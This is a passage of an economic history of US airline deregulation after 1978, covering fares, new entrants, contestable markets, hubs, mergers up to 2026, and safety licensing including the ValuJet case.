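After Congress passed the 1978 Act, the Board awarded routes almost as fast as airlines asked for them. *The Contestability of Airline Markets During the Transition to Deregulation* (Bailey and Panzar, 1981) counts 3,189 nonstop routes awarded in the first five months. At the start of 1980 the licensed airlines were flying only 2,449. About nine-tenths of the awards went to airlines that had held certificates before the Act, and airlines did not have to use the routes they were awarded.

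Airlines also changed their routes quickly. Between July 1978 and July 1979, the trunk and local service carriers began nonstop flights on 449 routes and ended them on 332. The five largest trunk carriers started 172 and dropped 173, so all the net growth came from the smaller carriers.

### The newcomers and how long they lasted

Before the Act, by Borenstein and Rose's count, 23 airlines had authority to fly jets on regulated routes, including the trunk carriers and a dozen local service, Alaskan and Hawaiian airlines. By 1984, 47 newcomers had joined them. Some were new companies, such as Midway Airlines, People Express and America West. Southwest, PSA and Air California had been intrastate airlines, and several others were commuter airlines that bought jets. World Airways, the charter company that had gone to court over its $89 fare, began scheduled flights between the coasts in 1979.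 The local service carriers, already among the 23, no longer faced the restrictions that had confined them to feeder work. One of them, Allegheny, renamed itself USAir in 1979 and became a national airline.

Most of the newcomers were gone within a few years. Between 1984 and 1987, 48 airlines, old and new, closed or sold themselves to a competitor. World gave up its scheduled flights in 1986. Of the airlines that had started interstate flying by 1984, seven were still operating in 1990. Only Southwest and America West lasted into the 2010s, America West under the name of US Airways, which it had bought. Another 18 newcomers arrived between 1993 and 1995. Two of them, AirTran and a new Frontier, were still flying in 2012.

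Six of the 23 established airlines, or about one in four, were still in business at the end of 2011, compared with roughly one in 24 of the first group of newcomers. Those six carried 59 percent of domestic traffic.

An airline that disappeared had not necessarily failed, since its owners may have sold it for a good price. Bankrupt airlines usually kept flying. Of the six airlines that each carried at least 5 percent of domestic traffic in 2011, all but Southwest had been through bankruptcy. Borenstein and Rose found that a bankruptcy had no measurable effect on total service at small and large airports. At medium-sized airports, total service fell by less than half the number of flights the bankrupt airline had offered.

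Fear of "destructive competition" lay behind the 1938 Act. Airlines have lost billions of dollars in every bad period since 1978, and their shareholders and workers have suffered. But investors kept putting money into the industry, and airlines complained far more often of too much capital than of too little.

The newcomers' failure rate is still odd, because most had much lower costs than the old airlines. Their costs per seat-mile were generally lower even though they flew shorter trips, which normally cost more per mile.

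### People Express, Midway and Southwest

People Express began flying from Newark in 1981. It offered very low fares, charged separately for meals and checked bags, and within five years was one of the larger airlines in the country. In 1985 it bought the old Frontier, a former local service carrier.

The established airlines could not afford to match People Express's fares on every seat. Instead, American sold a limited number of cheap seats on each flight to people who booked early and stayed over a Saturday night, which few business travellers would do. It kept the other seats for passengers who would pay more. This required sophisticated software to forecast demand, which People Express did not have. American later reported that such systems added about $500 million a year, or 5 percent, to its revenue in the early 1990s. People Express ran short of money in 1986 and merged into Continental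 the next year.

Midway Airlines started service from Chicago's Midway Airport in November 1979. It survived the large airlines' response for twelve years, longer than many people expected. In 1989 it bought a second base, in Philadelphia, from Eastern. Fuel prices jumped the following year, and Midway could not afford the expansion. It closed in November 1991 after a planned sale to Northwest fell through.

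Southwest flew its first interstate route, from Houston to New Orleans, in January 1979. Congress soon limited flights from its home airport, Love Field in Dallas, to destinations in Texas and the neighbouring states. Southwest grew slowly, with one type of aircraft and mostly direct flights, and often chose airports that the large airlines had neglected. Unlike the other two, it had spent more than seven years learning the business inside Texas, where the Board could not stop it.

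### Measuring the effect on fares

Average fares per mile, after inflation, fell steadily after 1978. They had also been falling before. The figures here are Borenstein and Rose's.

| Period | Change in real fare per mile, per year | Growth in traffic, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–1978 | −2.1% | 7.6% |
| 1978–1988 | −2.0% | 6.1% |
| 1988–2011 | −1.9% | 2.4% |

Nobody could tell from these figures alone that Congress had deregulated the industry. Larger jets were among the reasons travel became cheaper in the earlier decade, and the Board had begun to allow discounts before that decade ended. Fuel prices also jumped in 1973–74 and 1979–80, then dropped in the mid-1980s. A useful estimate of deregulation's effect has to compare actual fares with those the Board would have allowed in the same year.

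The usual substitute for that unknown figure is the Board's distance-based fare formula. The Transportation Department still updates it as the airlines' costs and productivity change, partly for use in fare negotiations with Canada, so higher fuel prices raise both the formula fare and the actual one. Borenstein and Rose compared the two for the trips passengers took, adding baggage and ticket-change fees to the actual fares. In 2011 passengers paid about 26 percent less than the formula fare. That saving was worth roughly $31 billion that year, if a 1 percent cut in fares produces about 1 percent more travel.

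Borenstein and Rose place only limited trust in this number, largely because of three assumptions in the formula. It assumes that airlines' productivity would have improved just as fast under the Board. It assumes that aircraft are 55 percent full, when in 2011 they were 83 percent full. It also gives a full coach fare, although passengers often paid less than that even in the 1970s. They cite an estimate by Richards that average coach fares in 1977 were already 15 percent below the formula.

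The economists Steven Morrison and Clifford Winston made a similar comparison for the years up to 1993. To deal with the productivity problem, they raised the formula fare by 8.7 percent for most of that period. The table shows the 2011 figures with their adjustment and the other two applied one at a time, with the published formula fare set at 100.

| Formula fare | Value | Actual fare, 2011 | Difference |
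|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 100 | 74 | 26% lower |
| Raised for productivity gains due to deregulation | 109 | 74 | 32% lower |
| Lowered for discounts common in 1977 | 85 | 74 | 13% lower |
| Lowered for fuller aircraft | 73 | 74 | 1% higher |

The last row comes from a short calculation. Moving from 55 to 83 percent full spreads the cost of a flight over 51 percent more passengers. If four-fifths of an airline's costs stay the same however many people are on board, the cost per passenger falls to:

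*0.2 + (0.8 ÷ 1.51) = 0.73*

This change removes the whole gain. But it is probably too harsh as an estimate of what the Board would have charged, because the Board's fares were largely why aircraft flew half-empty. The adjustment is more useful as a reminder that passengers in 2011 were buying a less comfortable flight than passengers in 1975.

A deeper difficulty is that the Board might have changed how it regulated. It might have adopted the incentive schemes that electricity regulators later used, and achieved some of the same savings. Or the airlines might have persuaded it to allow fare increases after the attacks of September 2001, when they had far too many seats.

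### Service, and who gained

In a 1986 book, Morrison and Winston tried to value service as well as fares. They compared air travel in 1977 with an estimate of what it would have been without regulation, and concluded that travellers would have gained about $6 billion a year and the airlines $2.5 billion, in 1977 dollars. Their figure for travellers is several times GAO's estimate from the same period, partly because they counted more frequent flights as a benefit, while GAO considered only fares. However, they wrote before most of the mergers of the 1980s, and their estimate depends on how much a passenger would pay to save an hour.

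Later data support them on flight frequency. Between 1984 and 2011, domestic flights nearly doubled, and the number of city pairs with nonstop service rose by more than 60 percent. For trips of a given length, a smaller share of passengers changed planes in 2011 than in 1979, although people often complain that deregulation made them change planes.

Seats became narrower and closer together, meals mostly disappeared, and full aircraft have no room for passengers from cancelled flights. Borenstein and Rose point out that airlines offering more room to every passenger have not done particularly well, which suggests that most people prefer a cheaper ticket. They blame congestion and delays mainly on the failure of airports and air traffic control to keep up with growth. They conclude that deregulation "likely" benefited consumers, a more cautious judgement than many economists made in the 1980s.

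The gains were very uneven. Fares fell more on long routes than short ones, and stayed higher where one airline dominated an airport. In 2011 nearly a third of economy passengers paid more than the formula fare for their route. Before the Act, Edwin Colodny of Allegheny had predicted that fares would fall on only part of the system, and he was at least partly right.

Passengers on the same flight also began paying very different fares. By 2001 the standard deviation of fares on a typical route was 72 percent of the average, so if the average fare was $200, it was common to pay $144 more or less. The spread narrowed later, as low-cost airlines grew and people could compare prices online.

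### The theory of contestable markets

The reformers knew that many routes would never support several airlines. A large aircraft costs less per seat than a small one. For a 1,500-mile flight with three-quarters of the seats filled, Bailey and Panzar put the cost per passenger at $81 in a 162-seat Boeing 727 and $69 in a 380-seat DC-10. One airline with one large aircraft therefore serves a route with only a few hundred passengers a day more cheaply than two airlines with small ones. In January 1980, a single trunk or local service carrier provided all the nonstop service on 1,161 of 1,686 routes.

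Elizabeth Bailey, then a member of the Board, and John Panzar, an economist at Bell Laboratories, argued that the industry did not need a regulator, though it might seem to, because its large costs were not sunk. If a competitor cuts prices, an airline can fly its aircraft on another route the next morning, whereas a gas company cannot move a pipe it has laid.

Suppose an airline has a route to itself, spends $80 per passenger and charges $120. A competitor that already serves both cities could move an aircraft onto the route, charge $110, make money until the fare came down, and then leave at little cost. If the first airline expects this, it will keep its fare close to $80 even if no competitor enters. Economists call such a market contestable.

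Bailey and Panzar tested the idea with fares from late 1979 and early 1980. On medium and long routes flown by local service carriers, they found prices consistent with almost perfect contestability, and concluded that the possibility of entry by trunk carriers was keeping fares down. The trunk carriers' own routes fit the idea less well, because fares there changed when a new airline actually arrived, which should not happen if the possibility of entry is enough. The period was also unusual because aircraft were scarce. In addition, Bailey was testing an assumption behind her own agency's policy.

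Of the 449 new nonstop services in Bailey and Panzar's figures, airlines started 270 between airports where they already operated and 170 where they already operated at one of the two. Only nine involved opening a station at both ends. Bailey and Panzar correctly took this as a sign that an airline could easily expand from an airport it already served. But it also meant that the potential competitors on a route were the few airlines already at its airports, and their number could fall.

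Later research found that fares depend on how many airlines actually fly a route and on which ones, with a low-cost airline lowering fares much more than another established one. The theory's weak point was timing. An established airline can cut its fares within hours, while a newcomer needs weeks to arrange gates, staff and advertising, so the profit that attracted the newcomer may be gone before it sells a ticket.

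### Private barriers to entry

Hardly anyone had expected the established airlines to reorganise their routes so quickly. The Board had awarded routes one at a time, which left most airlines with a patchwork of direct flights. Once airlines could choose their own routes, they brought flights together at a central airport, or hub, where passengers could change planes.

The arithmetic favours large hubs. An airline with flights from one hub to 20 other cities can sell tickets between the hub and each city, and also between any two of the cities:

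*20 + (20 × 19 ÷ 2) = 210 pairs of cities*

A newcomer that flies only from the hub to one of those cities can sell tickets between just that pair. The hub airline also fills seats on the route with passengers connecting to 19 other places, so it can offer more flights a day. The same advantage had counted against Dixie in 1941, but after deregulation no official had to weigh it.

Costs per passenger fall by roughly 15 percent when an airline doubles the traffic on its existing network, but barely fall when it doubles the network along with the traffic. Airlines therefore have a reason to concentrate flights, but these savings don't mean that a country the size of the United States could support only three or four airlines.

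Hubs also let airlines charge more. In 1990 GAO reported that fares at 15 airports dominated by one or two airlines were 27 percent higher than at 38 less concentrated ones. The Transportation Department found in 2001 that passengers at dominated hubs without low-fare competition paid 41 percent more than passengers on hub routes with it. Monopoly explains only part of these differences, because business travellers, who buy expensive tickets, make up more of the traffic at some hubs, and the higher fares there also pay for more nonstop flights. The 2001 figure also reflects the effect of low-fare airlines as much as the effect of hubs.

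American started the first frequent-flyer scheme at the beginning of the 1980s, and the other large airlines copied it. These schemes reward people for always flying with one airline, and the rewards are worth most on an airline that flies to many places from the passenger's home city. Employers often pay for the ticket, but the traveller usually picks the flight and keeps the points, so a new airline's lower fare saves money for the employer rather than the person choosing. In the late 1980s Eastern went further and gave $50 gift cheques to passengers boarding its shuttle.

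Travel agents had similar incentives. Until the late 1990s they sold more than 80 percent of tickets, using computer reservation systems that the large airlines had built and owned. An airline that owned a system could list its own flights first. The government restricted this practice in 1984 and again in 1992, then lifted the restrictions in 2004. By then passengers could search for flights themselves on the internet, and this barrier has faded more than any other from the 1980s.

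Access to airports has not become much easier. Cities had leased gates to the established airlines for decades at a time. At a few crowded airports, including Washington National and Chicago O'Hare, an airline also needed a slot, the right to land or take off at a certain hour. When the government let airlines buy and sell slots in 1986, it again grandfathered the existing holders, letting them keep nearly all of theirs.

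Established airlines could also fight a newcomer directly. The Justice Department sued American in 1999, claiming that the airline had cut fares and added flights at Dallas–Fort Worth until small low-fare airlines withdrew, and had then raised fares again. American won in 2001 and on appeal in 2003, because the government could not show that it had priced below its costs. That is hard to prove in an industry where carrying one more passenger costs almost nothing. But the courts had no obvious alternative test, since Congress had wanted airlines to cut fares.

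### From ten trunk carriers to four large airlines

Of the ten trunk carriers that remained in 1978, three are still flying.

| Trunk carrier | What happened after 1978 |
|---|---|
| American | Bought TWA in 2001, merged with US Airways in 2013 |
| Delta | Bought Western in 1987 and Northwest in 2008 |
| United | Merged with Continental in 2010 |
| National | Merged into Pan American, 1980 |
| Braniff | Closed, 1982 |
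| Western | Merged into Delta, 1987 |
| Eastern | Closed, 1991 |
| TWA | Sold to American, 2001 |
| Northwest | Merged into Delta, 2008 |
| Continental | Merged into United, 2010 |

The first wave of mergers came in the mid-1980s. The Transportation Department, which had inherited the Board's power over airline mergers, approved Northwest's purchase of Republic and TWA's purchase of Ozark over the Justice Department's opposition. Each pair of airlines shared a hub. The government was generally lenient about mergers at the time, and the belief that potential competition would hold down fares helped the airlines' case. That belief had also supported deregulation, but was much less essential there, because removing a barrier to entry makes sense even if entry is difficult. Letting two competitors merge is safe only if another airline can easily replace the one that disappears.

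The second wave of mergers followed the attacks of 2001, several bankruptcies and the financial crisis of 2008. Between 2005 and 2013, nine airlines merged into four: American, Delta, United and Southwest. According to GAO's *Airline Competition* (2026), the country now has fewer major airlines than at any time since 1978.

GAO reviewed 40 studies of the mergers completed between 2005 and 2016. The studies generally found higher fares and worse service, at least in the short run, on routes where the merger removed a competitor. Three of the strongest studies estimated the fare increase at 1 to 8 percent. On other routes, a merger could add a competitor because the combined airline had a larger network to expand from. Some mergers cut costs, but difficulty combining two workforces reduced or cancelled some of the expected savings.

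Over a longer period, GAO found that competition had increased. Fares including fees were higher in 2012 than in 2007, but by 2024 they had fallen below their 2007 level. The main change was the growth of very cheap airlines such as Spirit and Frontier, which charge separately for almost everything beyond the seat. However, GAO's figures end in 2024, and one of those airlines has since closed.

The four largest airlines have about four-fifths of the domestic market. A federal judge put their share of US airline revenue at 80 percent in 2024, with Alaska, the next largest, at 6 percent. The aviation data firm Cirium puts their share of domestic seats in late 2026 at about 80 percent, according to *Ngành hàng không Mỹ trước áp lực hợp nhất để tồn tại* (Báo Mới, 2026), a Vietnamese news report. Joel Rose's *Airline consolidation now rules the skies. Has it been good for passengers?* (2026) puts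 their share of the market at roughly three-quarters.

### How much concentration the licence had caused

These shares are higher than any in the Board's last years. In 1978 the four airlines that had been largest in 1948 still had about 62 percent of the trunk carriers' seat-miles, and a little less of the whole industry's. Seats, revenue and seat-miles are different measures, but the gap is too wide to be explained by that difference. National concentration rose after the government stopped restricting entry, so licensing cannot have been the only thing limiting the number of large airlines.

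Passengers, though, choose among the airlines that fly their route. Economists often measure concentration on a route with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the airlines' market shares. The index is 1 for a monopoly and 0.5 for two airlines with equal shares. Dividing 1 by the index gives the equivalent number of equal-sized airlines.

| Year | Average index on domestic routes | Equivalent number of equal airlines |
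|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 0.55 | 1.8 |
| 1986 | 0.41 | 2.4 |
| 2008–2011 | 0.46 | 2.2 |

By this measure, the typical route gained the equivalent of about half an airline in the first years of open entry, and later lost part of that gain. Routes to and from hubs were more concentrated than others in 1989, at 0.48 against 0.40, but the difference had almost vanished by 2011. Removing the licence probably had a larger effect than the table shows, because airlines had already been entering new routes for more than a year by 1980.

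A country can have fewer airlines but more competition on each route if the remaining airlines' routes overlap more. Four airlines that all fly between the same cities compete more than ten that each have a region to themselves. The Board had limited this overlap. But Justice Department officials told GAO that airlines that compete on hundreds of routes may hesitate to cut fares on one, for fear of retaliation on the others.

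The licensing requirement seems to have affected which airlines could compete more than how many did. Southwest, which the Board's rules would have kept out of the interstate market, became one of the country's four largest airlines. By about 2011 low-cost airlines had roughly a quarter of domestic traffic, and fares fall most when one of them enters a route. Before 1978, passengers outside California and Texas had very little of this low-cost competition.

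It is harder to say how much of the present concentration is left over from the old regime. American, Delta and United entered the open market with gates, slots and customers acquired over forty years of protected growth, which must have helped. But the other seven trunk carriers started with the same advantages and are gone. Borenstein and Rose attribute the later rise in concentration partly to hubs and loyalty schemes, and say that lenient merger policy made it worse. Nobody has separated the effects of these causes, and a stricter merger policy in the 1980s might have left the country with six or seven large airlines.

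### JetBlue, Spirit and the low-fare airlines in 2026

In July 2022 JetBlue, a low-cost airline that had started in 2000, agreed to buy Spirit, the largest of the very cheap airlines. The Justice Department sued, and in January 2024 Judge William Young blocked the purchase after a 17-day trial. He called Spirit a "uniquely disruptive competitor" whose low fares forced other airlines to lower theirs.

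There was damaging evidence that JetBlue intended to take seats out of Spirit's aircraft and charge its own, higher fares, and that it had assumed a 30 percent increase in its financial model. When the companies announced the deal, they competed on 54 nonstop routes, many more than in earlier airline mergers. Nancy Rose, who has also written with Borenstein, gave these details to a House subcommittee in *Testimony of Professor Nancy L. Rose* (2026).

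Spirit filed for bankruptcy in November 2024 and again in August 2025, and it stopped flying on May 2, 2026. The Trump administration had considered a $500 million rescue that would have given the government 90 percent of the company, but some of Spirit's creditors opposed it, according to CBS News' *Spirit Airlines shutting down after failed effort at government rescue deal*.

Critics of the ruling say the merger would have saved Spirit. Nancy Rose answers that "antitrust did not kill Spirit Airlines". Under JetBlue's own plan, Spirit's fares would have disappeared much sooner. The companies never argued in court that Spirit was failing, and its executives testified that they had a plan to return to profit. Frontier had also wanted to buy Spirit, whose board had warned in 2022 that a court was likely to object to a merger with JetBlue. Rose once held a senior post in the department that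 brought the case, so she is not a neutral judge of it, but the trial record supports her on what JetBlue intended.

The cause of Spirit's shutdown is less clear. The company blamed fuel, which had become much more expensive because of the war with Iran. AviationPros' *Spirit Airlines Seeks to Start Orderly Wind-Down to Sell Assets* reports that its chief financial officer put the extra cost at nearly $100 million in March and April alone. But Spirit had already lost more than $2.5 billion between the start of 2020 and its first bankruptcy. The large airlines had meanwhile learned to compete for its customers. Much like the restricted fares American used against People Express, Delta's basic economy ticket offers a low price to people who would otherwise fly with the newcomer, but does not lower the price for everyone else. A Delta executive described it in 2019 as "a defensive product".

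With Spirit's aircraft, JetBlue might have become a stronger competitor to the big four, or it might have collapsed under both companies' debts. By late 2026 JetBlue was in financial trouble on its own. It had an alliance with United that let customers earn and spend points on either airline, but United's chief executive rejected buying JetBlue outright (Corry, 2026, *United Airlines Scott Kirby rules out JetBlue merger*). In October he said that other airlines were "next up on the firing line", according to CAPA (2026), an aviation research firm.

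Other small airlines were merging. Alaska bought Hawaiian in 2024, and Allegiant completed its purchase of Sun Country in May 2026. Frontier was in financial difficulty. New airlines were still entering the market, and two low-fare ones, Avelo and Breeze, started flying in 2021. But the airlines GAO interviewed described a new disadvantage for small companies. Large airlines now earn a lot from credit cards that award frequent-flyer points, which helps them survive bad years. A small airline has fewer destinations to offer as rewards, so fewer people want its card.

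Kirby also proposed a merger between United and American, which would have joined two of the four largest airlines. American refused. Vasile (2026) reports in *United CEO Still Keen on Merger Prospects* that Kirby was still interested in November and thought the government could approve such a deal.

In September 2026 fares were 22 percent higher than a year earlier, according to official figures reported by Báo Mới. Oladipo and Shepardson (2026), in *'I'm going to drive'*, give an average domestic fare of about $469 for Thanksgiving, 57 percent more than in 2025. Higher fuel prices explain much of the increase and would have raised fares however the industry was structured. Airline executives expected to keep fares high even if fuel became cheaper, as long as people kept travelling. In the 1980s or 1990s that prospect would have attracted many new airlines, but by December 2026 it was too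 early to tell whether it would do so again.

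## Safety licensing of airlines before and after 1978

A company that wants to start an airline in the United States today needs a safety certificate from the FAA and a finding by the Transportation Department that it is fit to run an airline. It doesn't have to prove to either agency that passengers need another airline. The years since 1978 therefore show how many companies can pass safety licensing without also having to prove need, and whether flying became more dangerous as they were licensed.

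### The finding of fitness

The Department of Transportation inherited the Board's job of deciding whether an airline is "fit, willing, and able". Its *Information Packet on How to Become a Certificated Air Carrier* (2012) describes a three-part test of whether the managers have enough experience, whether the company has or can raise enough money, and whether its owners and managers have a history of safety violations or consumer fraud. US citizens must also own and control the company.

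The financial requirement is the most exact. Before its first flight, an applicant must have enough money for all its start-up costs and three months of normal operation, without counting any income from tickets. The Department takes three months' costs to be a quarter of the forecast for the first year. An airline that expects to spend $10 million before it opens and $60 million in its first year therefore needs:

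*$10 million + ($60 million ÷ 4) = $25 million*

In 2012 the fee for scheduled domestic service was $850, and the Department told applicants to allow at least four months after filing a complete application. Anyone may support or oppose an application within 21 days. If the Department is satisfied, it usually issues a "show cause" order, as Kahn's Board did at Midway, and gives objectors about two weeks to respond. According to GAO's *Certification of New Airlines* (1996), competitors can question the applicant's fitness at this stage. They can argue that a newcomer has too little money, but showing that a route already has enough airlines would not help them. The Department now considers "public convenience and necessity" only for flights to other countries.

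The Department of Transportation usually attaches limits to a new licence, such as a maximum number of aircraft, and the airline must establish its fitness again before it exceeds them. According to the Department's *U.S. Air Carriers*, the airline also loses its authority if it does not start flying within a year, unless it shows good cause for more time. A company therefore can't easily keep a licence in reserve, the way the trunk carriers kept routes they did not fly.

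### The FAA's certificate

The FAA must still issue a certificate to any applicant that can operate safely. For large airlines, FAA's *Introduction to Certification* describes five phases:

1. The company explains its plans and asks for a formal meeting.
2. It submits its application, and the FAA decides whether to accept it.
3. Inspectors check whether the airline's systems, as designed, meet the safety rules.
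4. Inspectors watch those systems in operation, including on proving flights.
5. The FAA issues the certificate and a document listing what the airline may do.

The applicant must finish certain tasks at each of three "gates" before it can continue. The process has taken from six months to three years, depending mainly on how well the applicant prepared.

GAO found that in the mid-1990s FAA inspectors spent an average of 1,835 hours certifying a new airline, at a cost of about $150,000. The Department of Transportation spent roughly another $4,000 on the fitness review. Successful applicants paid an average of $760, all of it to the Department, so the government bore over 99 percent of the cost.

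GAO also traced what happened to all 180 companies that applied between January 1990 and July 1995.

| Position in July 1995 | Applicants |
|---|---|
| Started flying and still in business | 57 |
| Started flying but stopped | 33 |
| Found fit but not flying | 33 |
| Withdrew, or the Department dismissed or refused the application | 47 |
| Awaiting a decision on fitness | 10 |

Lack of money was the usual obstacle. One applicant planned to raise 98 percent of its capital from state development funds, which never became available. Other applicants did not know enough about the business. One company planned to fly only DC-9 jets, but even after extensive help from FAA inspectors, it submitted maintenance manuals that explained how to replace propellers. The FAA gave up on the company after about 1,800 hours of work.

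Half of the 180 applicants in GAO's count started flying, while none of the 79 that Ascik counted between 1950 and the late 1970s received a trunk certificate. The groups are not strictly comparable, because GAO's includes small commuter airlines, many of which the Board would have exempted from the need test. Even so, the safety and fitness reviews stopped companies that lacked money or competence and let many others through. The Department estimated that new airlines saved passengers about $4 billion a year, compared with the $13.5 million the FAA spent certifying 90 of them over five and a half years. The Department was responsible for promoting new airlines, which gave it some reason to overstate the benefit, but the benefit would be many times the cost even if the estimate were far too high.

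### Accident rates after deregulation

Oster and Zorn explain in *Deregulation's Impact On Airline Safety* that critics of deregulation feared competition would push established airlines to cut corners, and that new jet airlines would lack their experience. In the eleven years to 1978, US airlines had 387 accidents, in which 1,955 people died. In the next eleven years they flew far more but had 237 accidents, in which 1,139 people died. The accident rate fell from 6.5 to 3.5 per million departures.

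Flying had been getting safer for decades before 1978, and it might have improved faster afterwards if the Board had kept control. Nancy Rose's *Fear of Flying?* (1991) tested this by extending the 1955–1977 trend in large airlines' accident rates. Rates after 1978 stayed close to the extended trend, and she found no statistically significant effect of deregulation. They were slightly above the trend from 1987 to 1990, but four years were too few to tell whether this was chance. Adib Kanafani and Theodore Keeler, whose studies covered new as well as established airlines, also found no evidence that deregulation had slowed the improvement. Later data look a little less favourable. The death rate on jets continued to fall, but the accident rate stopped falling after about 1980, probably because safety technology was no longer improving as quickly.

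Oster and Zorn, whose results Rose reports, sorted accidents up to 1985 by the event that started each one. Among the trunk and local service carriers, the total accident rate was 54 percent lower after deregulation than before. The rate of accidents that began with pilot error fell at least as much as the total, and the rate for equipment failure fell by 71 percent. The equipment failure rate should have risen if airlines had been saving money on maintenance. Another study, of 42 jet engines at seven airlines, found that after deregulation the engines went longer between workshop visits but were no more likely to shut down in flight.

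Deregulation could also have affected safety by changing how people travelled. In many small towns, commuter airlines with small aircraft replaced jets, and commuter airlines had a worse safety record. But the commuter airlines that took over were mostly large and relatively safe, and they made fewer stops. Oster and Zorn compared the risks, counting the flights in a trip on 60 routes where commuter airlines had replaced jets.

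| | Trunk carriers | 20 largest commuter airlines |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths per million passengers on each flight | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| Average flights per trip | 1.59 | 1.30 |
| Deaths per million trips | 0.60 | 0.87 |

People who had flown on the jets therefore faced a somewhat higher risk. But the commuter airlines more than doubled the number of departures, which attracted some people who would otherwise have driven. Driving the same trips carried an estimated risk of 1.9 to 2.3 deaths per million.

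Low fares also persuaded people elsewhere to fly instead of drive. One study estimated this saved about 1,700 lives a year. Rose thought that figure implausibly high because it would mean most of the growth in air travel came from people giving up car trips. But she pointed out that even a fifth of that effect would save more than 300 lives a year, which exceeded the number of passengers killed on US airlines in any of the previous ten years.

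In 2014, Borenstein and Rose found little evidence that economic regulation had made flying much safer or more dangerous. No one can know how safe flying would have been in the 1980s under the Board, but a large increase in danger would probably have shown up in these figures.

### Profits and accidents

Supporters of regulation argued that airlines need secure profits to pay for safety. Early studies did not support this claim. One compared eleven trunk carriers in the 1960s and found no significant link between profits and accidents, but it covered so few airlines and crashes that it could easily have missed a real link.

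Rose used much more data, from 35 airlines between 1957 and 1986. When an airline's operating margin (its operating profit as a share of revenue) rose by five percentage points, its accident rate the next year was about 5 percent lower and its fatal accident rate more than 15 percent lower. A separate study of nearly 100 airlines found a similar result for total accidents. The link was strongest for small and medium-sized airlines and may not have existed for the largest.

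This is some of the best evidence that economic pressure can make flying less safe, but it only weakly supports the Board's policy. The Board gave the most protection to the large airlines, whose safety seemed to depend least on profits. Keeping new airlines out also did not make the trunk carriers reliably profitable. Regulators can address the problem without limiting the number of airlines by requiring every airline to hold a cash reserve and inspecting those in financial trouble more often.

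### The newcomers' safety record

Arnold Barnett and Mary Higgins calculated the chance that a passenger on a domestic jet flight would die. Their results, which Rose summarises, were less reassuring about the new jet airlines.

| Airlines and period | Risk of death per flight |
|---|---|
| All, 1971–1978 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| All, 1979–1986 | 1 in 7.4 million |
| Established airlines, 1979–1986 | 1 in 11.8 million |
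| 19 new airlines, 1979–1986 | 1 in 870,000 |

The newcomers' figure is more than thirteen times the established airlines', but it is based on only three fatal accidents, one at each of three of the nineteen new companies. If the newcomers' true risk averaged one fatal accident over such a period, they would have three or more about 8 percent of the time by chance. Their true risk could therefore have been a third of the measured one. That would still be more than four times the risk on established airlines, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

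The newcomers had little effect on the average passenger's risk because they made only about 5 percent of the flights, if the figures in the table are consistent. Including them raises the risk for 1979–1986 from 1 in 11.8 million to 1 in 7.4 million, still a third of the risk before deregulation.

GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1996) found a similar pattern among a later group. It compared the 1990–1994 safety records of 79 airlines in their first five years with those of 203 older airlines. It called an airline large if its aircraft had more than 30 seats. Incidents, such as engine malfunctions, are less serious than accidents.

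| Per 100,000 departures | New large | Established large | New commuter | Established commuter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 1.35 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Incidents | 11.5 | 5.1 | 7.6 | 5.8 |
| Enforcement actions | 64.3 | 7.8 | 7.0 | 6.2 |

New commuter airlines had almost the same accident rate as established ones. The new large airlines had a much higher rate, but GAO's figures imply that they had only four accidents in about 296,000 departures. At the established airlines' rate, they would have had roughly one. An accident in these statistics can be anything from a crash that kills everyone aboard to a single broken bone.

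Incidents are more common than accidents and so give a steadier measure. The new large airlines had a little over twice the incident rate of the established ones. They also had eight times as many enforcement actions, but that figure exaggerates the difference because FAA inspectors checked them once every 20 departures, compared with once every 66 for the established airlines. Still, inspecting them three times as often can't easily account for the whole gap.

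The problems were concentrated in a few companies. Of the 29 new large airlines, 26 had no accidents, and ten received about three-quarters of the enforcement actions. Incidents tended to become more frequent after the first year, and FAA officials suggested that some airlines had added aircraft faster than they could train staff and organise maintenance. As with the postwar nonskeds, a regulator could reasonably have watched all the young airlines more closely and grounded the bad ones.

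### ValuJet

The FAA had not done this consistently. ValuJet, a low-fare airline based in Atlanta, started in October 1993 with two aircraft and had 47 about two years later. Through 1994 its incident rate was 40 percent above the average for new large airlines, but the FAA inspected it about a third as often.

Inspectors recorded 35 violations at ValuJet during a detailed inspection in October 1994. The FAA fined the airline $8,500 for the two most serious, which were flying with broken cargo door locks and making more than 140 flights with a leaking hydraulic line. A second detailed inspection, in September 1995, found 58 violations. In February 1996 the FAA began a special review, and its preliminary report on May 6 listed 130 findings. Five days later a ValuJet aircraft crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people aboard. A fire had started in the cargo hold, which was carrying oxygen generators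 that a maintenance contractor had packed without making them safe.

The FAA then examined ValuJet intensively for 30 days, and in June the company agreed to stop flying. It needed both federal approvals to start again. The FAA returned its safety certificate on August 29, and the Transportation Department tentatively found it fit the same day. ValuJet resumed flights on September 30 with up to nine aircraft. The following year it merged with a smaller airline and took that company's name, AirTran.

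The FAA's review after the crash recommended closer supervision of new airlines for at least their first five years. GAO also pointed to older weaknesses, including poor databases and inspectors who had not been trained on the aircraft they inspected. In 1987 GAO had urged the FAA to direct its inspections to the riskiest airlines, but the computer system for identifying them was not due to be fully working until 1999.

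There was a strong case for stricter supervision, but the ValuJet crash does not justify a return to the need test. Before the crash, the FAA already had the power to fine the airline heavily or ground it, and had found good reasons to do so. A need test would have assessed whether Atlanta had enough flights, without checking the condition of ValuJet's hydraulic lines.

### How safety licensing favours established airlines

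A new airline has to pay for aircraft, managers, manuals and training before it can earn anything, because the Transportation Department does not let it take payment for tickets until its authority is in effect. GAO reports that since October 1995 the FAA has also required signed contracts or letters of agreement for aircraft and facilities before it reviews an applicant's manuals. This keeps inspectors from wasting time on companies that will never raise the money, but it makes waiting expensive for those that have raised it.

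Suppose a new airline spends $1.5 million a month on leases and staff while it waits for certification. A six-month delay costs it $9 million, or $18 per passenger if it carries 500,000 people in its first year. An established airline that wants to fly the same route already has its certificate and does not have to repeat the process.

The length of the wait depends partly on how many inspectors are available. In 1996 the FAA had about 2,500, who oversaw 7,300 scheduled airliners along with charter and private aircraft, repair stations and pilots. The FAA was still trying to shorten its queues in January 2024, when it introduced a new procedure for smaller operators, according to its *14 CFR Part 135 Certification Process*.

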